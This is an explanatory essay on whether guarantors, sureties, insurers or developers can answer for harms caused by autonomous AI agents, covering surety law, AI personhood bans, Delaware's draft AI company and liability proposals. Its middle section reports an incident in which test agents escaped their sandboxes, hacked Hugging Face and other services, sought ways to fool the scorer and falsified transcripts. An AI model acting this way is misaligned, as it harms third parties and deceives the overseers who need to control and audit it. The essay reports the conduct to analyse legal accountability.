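# Whether a human guarantor can answer for an autonomous AI's future harms

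## What does it mean to answer for harm done by another?

A guarantor, or surety, promises a third party to answer for another's debt, default or wrongdoing. In law, the principal is the one whose debt or conduct is guaranteed, and the obligee is the party who receives the promise and can claim on it. When a father guarantees his daughter's rent, he is the guarantor, she is the principal and the landlord is the obligee. The practice assumes that the loss will be small enough for somebody to pay and that somebody can find the principal afterwards, though these assumptions usually go unstated. Both may fail for an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. Whether a human guarantor can still answer for such an agent is partly a question of law and partly one of money and engineering.

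The classic wording comes from section 4 of the English Statute of Frauds of 1677. It bars court actions on a promise "to answere for the debt default or miscarriages of another person" (British History Online, in the old spelling) unless the promise, or some note of it, is in writing and signed by the person who made it or that person's agent. A debt is money owed, and a default is a failure to do what one undertook to do. A miscarriage, in this old legal sense, is a wrongful act, so the phrase also covers a promise to make good damage that another person causes.

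Parliament required guarantees to be in writing because of perjury. Witnesses could swear to spoken agreements that nobody had made, and the courts of the day had poor means of catching them. *Section 4 Statute of Frauds is alive and well*, in Litigation Letter, summarises the House of Lords judgment that explained this. The Lords also recognised that a party who had relied on a real spoken promise could lose because the promise was not in writing.

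### Who pays first, and who bears the loss

That judgment concerned an ordinary commercial guarantee. Actionstrength supplied workers to Inglen, the main contractor on a building project for the glassmaker Saint-Gobain. Actionstrength said Saint-Gobain had promised to make sure it was paid if it kept its workers on the site. The trade magazine Building reported that Inglen became insolvent owing £1.3 million. Actionstrength sued Saint-Gobain and lost in 2003 because nobody had written the promise down.

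With a signed document, the usual order for a guarantee would have applied. The principal owes the money first, and the guarantor pays if the principal does not. Surety law gives the guarantor several rights and defences, including the right to try to recover the sum from the principal. In theory the loss therefore ultimately falls on the principal, but obligees mostly call on a guarantee when the principal has no money left, so the guarantor bears the loss.

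An indemnity is similar but does not depend on anyone else's default. The person who gives it promises to cover a loss whether or not anyone else is liable for it. For example, a couple who hire a village hall for their wedding may agree to indemnify its owners. If a guest slips and sues the owners, the owners pay the guest and the couple reimburse the owners. English law will enforce even a spoken indemnity because it falls outside section 4.

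Insurance is a promise to cover a defined loss, sold for a premium by a business that pools many such risks. Legislators often make car insurance compulsory. A Tennessee act indexed by CTAS (2026), an advisory service for the state's counties, generally bars officials from registering a vehicle for the first time without proof of insurance. After a crash, the insurer pays the injured person. Unlike a surety, it normally cannot recover the money from its own customer, so the loss stays with the insurer and, through premiums, with other policyholders. The driver remains responsible for anything above the policy limit.

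A bond is a written promise, often backed by money or collateral, to pay up to a fixed sum if someone breaks a stated condition. The fixed sum is called the penal sum, and losing the pledged money is called forfeiture. A tenant's security deposit is a simple version. The landlord holds a month's rent from the start and keeps some or all of it if the tenant damages the kitchen, so the tenant bears that loss. If the repairs cost three months' rent, the landlord must sue for the rest or absorb it. When a surety company backs a bond, the company pays and then seeks repayment from its customer.

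All of these begin with somebody's consent, but the law can also put a person in the guarantor's position without it. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. If a restaurant's courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist may sue either the courier or the restaurant, and will nearly always choose the restaurant because it has the money or the insurance. The restaurant could in theory recover what it pays from the courier, but it rarely does, so it bears the loss itself.

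Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A company whose kettle explodes because of a manufacturing defect must pay the scalded customer even if it took all reasonable care. The company usually bears the final cost, though it may recover something from the supplier of a faulty part. Strict liability changes what the victim has to prove. It does not by itself make anyone answer for another person's act, but legislators can combine it with any of the other arrangements.

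### Four tests

A promise to pay is only one of the things that people want from a guarantor. Four tests make it easier to compare arrangements:

- Payment: do the victims receive their money, in full and without years of delay?
- Prevention: does somebody with influence over the principal have enough at stake to use it before the harm happens?
- Stopping: can anyone halt the agent once it has begun to do damage, or recover it if it has gone?
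- Accountability: is there someone who must explain what happened and accept the blame?

Someone who answers for another's harm may be able to pay for it without being able to stop it. If an insured drunk driver hits someone, his insurer will compensate the victim up to the policy limit, but nobody at the insurance company can stop him from driving.

Proposals about AI divide along the same lines. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies for harm by AI agents: ordinary liability for civil wrongs, immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and no-fault funds that pay victims quickly without deciding blame. A no-fault fund would do well on payment but give up accountability by design. Immunity is meant to aid prevention, since its supporters hope that companies shielded from lawsuits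 will be open about their practices, but victims of any harm that still occurs could not sue those companies.

### Why somebody else must answer for an AI

Legal personhood is the ability to bear legal rights and duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that humans have it and so do companies, which own property, sign contracts and pay damages although they cannot vote. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) notes that tradition credits the idea of an artificial person to Pope Innocent IV, who used it in a commentary of 1250 to describe how monasteries, which have no soul, could have certain rights.

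Under current US law, AI systems are not persons with rights and duties of their own, and it is not yet settled whether they count as products, services, platforms or something else, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). An agent may move large sums of money, but the money legally belongs to someone else, so a court that ordered the agent to pay damages would find nothing of the agent's to seize. Someone else must therefore answer for the harm if anyone is to. Vicarious liability does not fit neatly, because it requires an employee to have committed a wrong, and in law only a person can do that.

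In simple cases a tribunal can quickly identify who must answer for the harm. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after travelling. The airline refused his claim. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found for him and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, as Haykel recounts. Part of the airline's case had amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected.

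Fault is harder to find when an agent acts by itself and its makers took precautions. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even where nobody was grossly negligent. AI Frontiers extends this reasoning to more serious cases, arguing that if an agent independently commits a crime or injures someone, the victim may struggle to prove that any particular person or company was at fault. Patrick Callahan, who chairs a Delaware committee on business uses of AI, told a meeting in June 2026 that agents are already making transactions with no clear party to answer for them when things go wrong (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

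### Laws against AI personhood, and a proposal for AI companies

American state legislators have mostly responded by trying to ensure that the AI itself can never answer for harm. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, which it lists alongside bodies of water, weather, plants and astronomical objects. A Tennessee act of April 2026 instead excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

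Some sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood give religious reasons, while others worry about who will take the blame. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Its sponsor wanted to be sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). An Ohio bill aims to abolish the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it", in Ohio Capital Journal's paraphrase (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). A Kentucky legislator proposed a law in September 2026 confirming that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

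The bans probably change little for now. AI systems already had no rights or duties, so the main effect, as AI Frontiers points out, is to stop judges from recognising any. Ruling out the AI as a defendant also does not make anyone else liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, liable as manufacturers under ordinary product law. It would void contracts that pass this liability on to smaller firms and bar developers from pleading that a model "acted on its own".

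Kaste (2026), however, reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI as well as its maker. AI Frontiers argues that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a court could threaten to take these away if the agent owned them. It is unknown whether such a threat would influence an AI system's behaviour, and property rights might equally help a badly behaved agent accumulate wealth and power. Hoel and Aguirre regard granting AI almost any rights as a slippery slope towards disempowering humans.

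Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a plan under which a person or firm would only partly answer for a company run by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" whose day-to-day manager is an AI agent. (Nay runs the firm Norm Ai, which leads the industry side of the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) The company could hold property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or a firm, would have to keep enough capital in it. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) adds an exception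 for activities that the member knew or should have known fell outside the company's stated purpose. The plan was still a draft in mid-November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

Of the four tests, the plan does best on stopping the agent, at least on paper. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires an applicant to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent, and to describe its emergency measures for halting unauthorised activity. An applicant could, however, swear to this ability without having it. The applicant must also open its records to state auditors, which helps with accountability, though Quinn notes that the public would have no right to see many of them. Payment looks doubtful, because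 victims could claim on the company's capital but, in most cases, on nothing else once it ran out. The member's own risk would mostly end at the same point, which weakens the motive for prevention. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield excessively generous, and in October 2026 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, demanded the state's documents on the plan, as TechSpot reported.

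### Harms too large, agents out of reach

A guarantee is worth no more than its guarantor can pay. Anybody can refund $31.43 worth of eggs, but the Future of Life Institute drafted its bill with larger harms in mind, such as a model helping a terrorist build a bioweapon, and harm on that scale could exceed the assets of any company or insurer. The guarantor would still owe the full amount, but the victims would not receive the part it couldn't pay. Delaware's draft does little to keep its companies away from such risks, since banking is the only business it excludes. When Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AI company could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he did not believe anyone would do it.

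A guarantor may also be unable to control the agent. The father who guarantees the rent can telephone his daughter. A developer may have no comparable hold on an agent that runs on strangers' computers, and it has none over copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. The 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, showed that an agent may act where nobody sent it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for their plan by warning that, without a lawful home, autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure "beyond the reach of any court". They may be right, but a scheme that demands capital, audits and an off switch will mostly attract operators whom the courts could have reached anyway. For the others, a guarantor could at best pay for damage already done while the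 agent kept running and causing more.

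## Who has been made to answer for AI agents so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. This is close to the easiest case for holding a guarantor responsible, because OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage, controlled the computers the agents ran on, and soon admitted that the agents were its. Yet there is still no public sign that OpenAI has paid Hugging Face anything, and it is not obvious that American law would require it to.

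### How a test became a break-in

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack and what safeguards it will need on release, so it had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to allow it unrestricted internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release.

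Persistence was poorly suited to this test because some of the exercises may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. The agents rarely gave up on these, and they made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had had warnings. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages that they could all reach from their sandboxes. By 26 May some of them had also used the store to get onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both things around then, but the leaders who handled the later security alerts did not grasp their significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, which the on-call responders advised did not need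 to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the store. Responders then discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 found a new message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Together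 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on.

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. They had also read in the published ExploitGym paper that scoring would also consider how an agent had obtained its flag. They therefore put much of their effort into finding ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, finding answers to the exercises. The effort to fool the scorer was wasted, because OpenAI's own version did not check how flags were obtained.

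On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the web and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days the agents used the credentials, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its server processes, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copy four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies to stage the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

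Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by itself, with AI tools that sift its security logs. It reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert inside OpenAI's network led its staff to agents that had by then gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The agents had left behind files that included Hugging Face credentials. When the two companies shared their findings on 20 July, they realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

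California's attorney general gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI itself said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, OpenAI found out nearly a week after the main attack. The attack had already wound down by then, partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI could have halted the agents at any point, which is the power Delaware's draft law would have applicants swear they have, but this made no difference because the people who held that power did not know they needed to use it. Within days of making the connection, OpenAI shut down the prototype's whole family of models, apart from one little-used version that it found still running on 29 July.

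### The cost of finding out

Someone who answers for an agent has to be able to explain what it did, and in OpenAI's case that was expensive. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that they had used AI tools to search more than 7 billion log entries, which took 3 million hours of processing on specialised chips. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reported that three infrastructure experts valued that computing at between $4 million and $15 million. She thought $7 million was a safe estimate, but OpenAI may simply have diverted computing power from its research budget. Fortune (2026) later reported that new security controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI said the controls were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

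Paying for an explanation may not always produce a reliable one. The agents had researched at length how to alter their own transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified something in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they saw were small. But the outside investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and a more determined effort at concealment might well have gone undetected.

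After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same kind of thing, according to Forlini. By late July, OpenAI had identified four other services that its agents breached during the attack, and more incidents came out later. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a widely used code repository and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

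### California v. OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then, another party had already filed a separate suit on the premise that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says that suit is without merit.

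The state filed its own case in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the break-in throughout as OpenAI's attack and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all of these incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and other material that was mostly public already.

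The state relies on two legal theories. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI committed fraud by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. The second is public nuisance, which covers things that harm or endanger the community at large. It once dealt mostly with things like blocked roads and foul-smelling trades, and the state now applies it to experiments that could put any computer connected to the internet at risk. Neither theory requires proof that anybody at OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Both also suit cases where many people each suffer a small harm. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised its users, about 18 million people according to Fortune (2026), to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and hardly any of them would sue over a few minutes' work.

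OpenAI does not deny that the agents were its own. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards. It is fair to point out that other companies have the same problem, but this is a weak defence, because if such incidents are common, they are also easier to foresee.

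Hugging Face may recover little of its money even if California wins. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the risky practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has also asked the court to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). But in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that restitution under the Unfair Competition Law means giving back money or property that the defendant took from someone, or in which that person had an ownership interest. Hugging Face spent its money on outside specialists and on staff who worked round the clock, and none of it went to OpenAI.

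The other remedies do not compensate victims directly. Penalties go to public funds, and they could be small. If each of the 80-odd losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, far less than the investigation cost. The total would be much larger if the court counted every person whom OpenAI misled. Profits are hard to identify when the main cause was a prototype that OpenAI never sold. An order to end a nuisance can be expensive. California courts ordered paint manufacturers to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from old houses, and the manufacturers settled in 2019 for $305 million. But that money pays to remove a danger rather than to compensate people already harmed. The suit could do a lot for prevention and accountability but almost nothing to meet the payment test. It is only a few weeks old and a long way from judgment.

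### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to developing better cyber defences. He did not sue. Ticong (2026) noted in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that OpenAI was helping with the forensic investigation, but it had not publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot reported on them. Delangue told CNN on 31 July that the two companies were having "good conversations". It is unclear whether anything came of them.

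Even the full $100 million of computing power would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense, because Delangue wanted it for developers and researchers generally. There seems to be no public figure for what the break-in cost Hugging Face itself. It evidently did not destroy the company's business, because the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.9 billion.

Delangue's reasons for not suing suggest that lawsuits may not be an adequate substitute for a guarantee. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight the frontier developers in court. Delangue also said OpenAI had been a good partner before the intrusion. Victims often have commercial reasons not to sue, and these are likely to be stronger where a few developers supply much of the industry. If a company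 worth billions would rather negotiate than sue, a small business whose records the agents had copied probably wouldn't sue either.

### What a victim could claim today

If Hugging Face had sued for its losses, the obvious claim would have been negligence. It would have had to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Hugging Face could have pointed to evidence of carelessness. OpenAI let a test continue after the alarm of 27 June and restarted testing two days after finding that its software store had been taken over. It also concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

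The type of loss would have been a bigger obstacle. American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the victim's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and the California Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Hugging Face would have had a better case than those businesses, because the agents got into its own machines and it had to rebuild some of them. A court would still have had to decide whether a compromised server counts as damaged property. It would almost certainly have found no property damage to the many users who only had to change their tokens.

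Strict product liability would help only with products that a manufacturer puts on the market. The prototype was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the version that took part in the attack had reduced safeguards and was not. It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a product, and several plaintiffs are now testing that question in suits against OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a California court, pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, with negligence as an alternative. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued in June on similar grounds, added a public nuisance claim, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Even if these plaintiffs win, their cases concern a product that OpenAI offered to the public, whereas a test that escapes the laboratory looks more like an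 industrial accident than a defective consumer product.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In many cases, it also lets victims sue for their losses once these reach $5,000 within a year. If a human employee of OpenAI had done what the agents did, the company would have faced serious legal trouble. One agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning log, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a person had written that, it would be strong evidence of intent. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and no OpenAI employee seems to have had the intent that the agent's log suggests. Forlini describes the law as unclear on whether such agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company. A claim for negligent software design would be the most natural way around this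 difficulty, but the Act expressly rules out bringing such a claim under it.

The break-in does not fit well into any of the existing categories. It was too deliberate to look like an ordinary accident, but nobody whom the law recognises did it deliberately. A court could stretch one of the categories to cover it. Judges took decades to do something similar for railways and mass-produced goods in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

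### Proposals to make developers liable

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Future of Life Institute's model bill contains a similar bar. The California law matters for OpenAI, which has described the break-in as a set of dangerous actions "that no human directed". But AB 316 doesn't give victims a new claim. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant may still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen what happened.

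Other proposals would create a legal claim. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that only deploys someone else's system would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle the dispute in the ChatGPT cases over whether software is a product. But the sponsors mainly had in mind chatbots that harm their users, and the bill fits less well for a company that has never bought or used the system that attacked it.

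A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, came closer to the facts of the Hugging Face case, although it did not pass that year. Roughly, it would have made the developer of a powerful model strictly liable to people who were not its users if the model did something that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong in a human, and if no user had intended or could have foreseen it. The court would not have to find that anyone at the company had a guilty mind. This is close to vicarious liability, except that the wrongdoer is an AI agent instead of an employee. The main objection is that a developer would have to pay even when it had taken every sensible precaution, which might discourage useful work. The usual answer is that a developer who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. That answer has some force, but the incentive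 is limited by how much the developer can afford to pay.

The European Union has gone furthest in legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability for defects is strict. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume them. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can generally turn to its importer or its representative there. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and member states can no longer set an overall cap on damages, as the old rules allowed.

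The directive is narrower about which harms count. Only human beings can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market. Nor is it liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this second defence. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business. The European Commission proposed a companion law to help victims with claims based on fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

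The directive, the AI LEAD Act and AB 316 don't require proof that somebody can pay, as Tennessee does when people register a car. They establish who owes the money and leave the victim to collect it. The EU's legislators foresaw that a manufacturer might be insolvent, and the directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for people who would get nothing as a result. It suggests that these schemes not draw on public revenue.

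## What does surety law require of a guarantor?

A company that is liable for damage its agents cause may still be unwilling or unable to pay. Property owners have long had the same worry about builders, and surety companies sell bonds to address it. These bonds are the most developed form of promise to answer for someone else.

### How a performance bond works

In 1989 the property company Talbot Partners hired Cates Construction to build condominiums in Malibu, California, within eight months. Talbot required a performance bond, which is a surety's guarantee that the builder will carry out its contract, and Transamerica issued one. Cates was the principal, Talbot the obligee and Transamerica the surety. The penal sum was $3.9 million, the full contract price. Talbot paid a $27,000 premium for this bond and a second one that protected unpaid workers and suppliers. Cates agreed to repay Transamerica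 anything it paid out in good faith.

The work ran late, and in November 1990 Talbot told Transamerica that Cates was about to default and demanded performance under the bond. Cates walked off the site in December. According to *Default*, a guidance page from the Texas Department of Transportation, a surety in this position usually has three options: take over the job, bring in a new contractor or pay the penal sum. Transamerica at first did none of these, because it thought Talbot might have broken the contract by withholding payment. It began completing the job in March 1991, and Talbot's bank foreclosed on the property in June.

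In *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999), a majority of the Supreme Court of California confirmed that a surety, Transamerica, owed the obligee, Talbot, damages for the builder's delay as well as for the unfinished building. A judge had earlier found that a proper investigation would have shown that the builder, Cates, was in default, and had awarded Talbot about $3.1 million against Cates and Transamerica. But the majority threw out $15 million in punitive damages for Transamerica's bad faith, partly because an obligee can bargain for interest and legal fees before it accepts a bond. Courts in several other states, including Colorado and Alaska, have allowed bad-faith claims against sureties. The majority's reasoning fits badly with harm by AI agents, because the victims would have had no part in negotiating the bond. Someone else, perhaps a state agency acting as obligee,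 would have to bargain for prompt payment on their behalf.

A surety owes nothing until the principal defaults, and courts can be strict about how an obligee declares a default. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) describes a 1994 case, *L&A Contracting v. Southern Concrete Services*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim because the "notices of default" never used the word "default". An abandoned building site is easy to recognise, but when an agent copies a company's private files, it may take years of litigation to establish that anyone has defaulted. A bond would therefore have to define the event that triggers payment. The surety would also have fewer options. It can hire another builder to finish a house, but nobody can make the files private again, so in most cases it could only pay.

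### What the surety can recover

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Suretyship and Guaranty, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1996. Hulse (2016), in *After the Guarantor Pays*, explains its definition of a surety. The obligee must be able to claim against the surety for the principal's obligation, but as between the two of them it must be the principal who ought to perform or bear the cost. Three rights follow from this:

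- Performance: the surety can ask a court to make the principal do what it owes once the obligation is due.
- Reimbursement: a surety that has paid can recover the money from the principal, along with reasonable expenses.
- Subrogation: the surety can take over the obligee's own rights, including any claim on collateral, but generally only after the obligee has received everything it is owed.

Subrogation matters most when the principal is bankrupt. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pearlman v. Reliance Insurance Co.* (1962), a contractor on the St Lawrence Seaway had run out of money, and its surety had paid about $350,000 to its workers and suppliers. The government had held back $87,737 of the contractor's earnings until the work was finished. The court gave the whole fund to the surety, ahead of the contractor's other creditors, but this covered only about a quarter of the surety's loss.

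These rights depend on showing who the principal is, which can be difficult when both parties profit. Hulse discusses *Honey v. Davis*, a 1997 case in which a landlord mortgaged its land to secure its tenant's loan for a shopping centre expansion. The project failed and the landlord lost the land. Five of the nine judges on Washington's Supreme Court held that the landlord was not a surety, partly because it stood to gain from the new buildings, so it could not recover its loss from the tenant. An AI developer that backs its customers' agents and earns money whenever they run could face the same argument unless a written agreement establishes that it is a surety.

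The right to performance comes late if a surety is meant to prevent harm. An older remedy applies when a principal endangers the surety before payment is due, for example by giving away its own assets, but Hulse notes that sureties seldom litigate it. Interfering informally is risky because, according to a court quoted in Wright, Constable & Skeen's *Surety Case Law Note*, a surety may be liable for "meddling in the affairs" of its principal until the obligee declares a default. Bail sureties traditionally have much stronger powers over the person they answer for, but a surety that wanted to inspect an AI company's safeguards, or to insist that it shut an agent down, would have to write these powers into its agreement with the company.

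Most of a surety's influence therefore comes before it signs. It vets its customers more like a bank vetting borrowers than like a car insurer, which sets its premiums to cover the crashes it expects. The California court quoted a description of such bonds as "premised on the idea that no losses should follow". Underwriters look for the "Three Cs" of capital, capacity and character (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2017). The premium is mainly a fee for this vetting and for the use of the surety's credit.

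Losses do occur, but they are small compared with the sums guaranteed. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America, a trade association, says sureties have paid over $28 billion in losses since 1998 on more than $11.5 trillion of exposure, or about 24 cents for every $100. Claims amounted to 20.5% of American surety premiums in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. A surety can charge Talbot $27,000 to guarantee $3.9 million only if it is confident it will rarely have to pay and can usually recover the money when it does. It would have far less evidence for that confidence with a frontier developer than with a builder.

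### If the principal is an AI

If a bond named an AI agent itself as the principal, the surety would lose all three of its rights. No court could order the agent to perform, though one could order whoever runs the agent to shut it down. The agent would have no money to reimburse anyone. Subrogation would fail because the victim would have no claim against the agent, and a surety cannot take over a right the victim did not have, as Justice Clark pointed out in *Pearlman*.

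It is unclear whether the surety would owe anything. Under section 2810 of the California Civil Code, a surety must pay despite a "mere personal disability" of the principal. For example, if a father guarantees a car loan that his 16-year-old son can legally cancel, the father still has to pay. But if the principal is not liable for some other reason, the surety usually isn't either. An AI seems closer to the second case, because a 16-year-old is a person and an AI is not. However, the section makes an exception for a surety who knew of the defence when taking on the liability, and anyone who guarantees an AI today can be presumed to know that it cannot owe money. Against that, another rule in the California Civil Code's *Liability Of Sureties* (2007) limits the surety's obligation to the size of the principal's, which here is zero.

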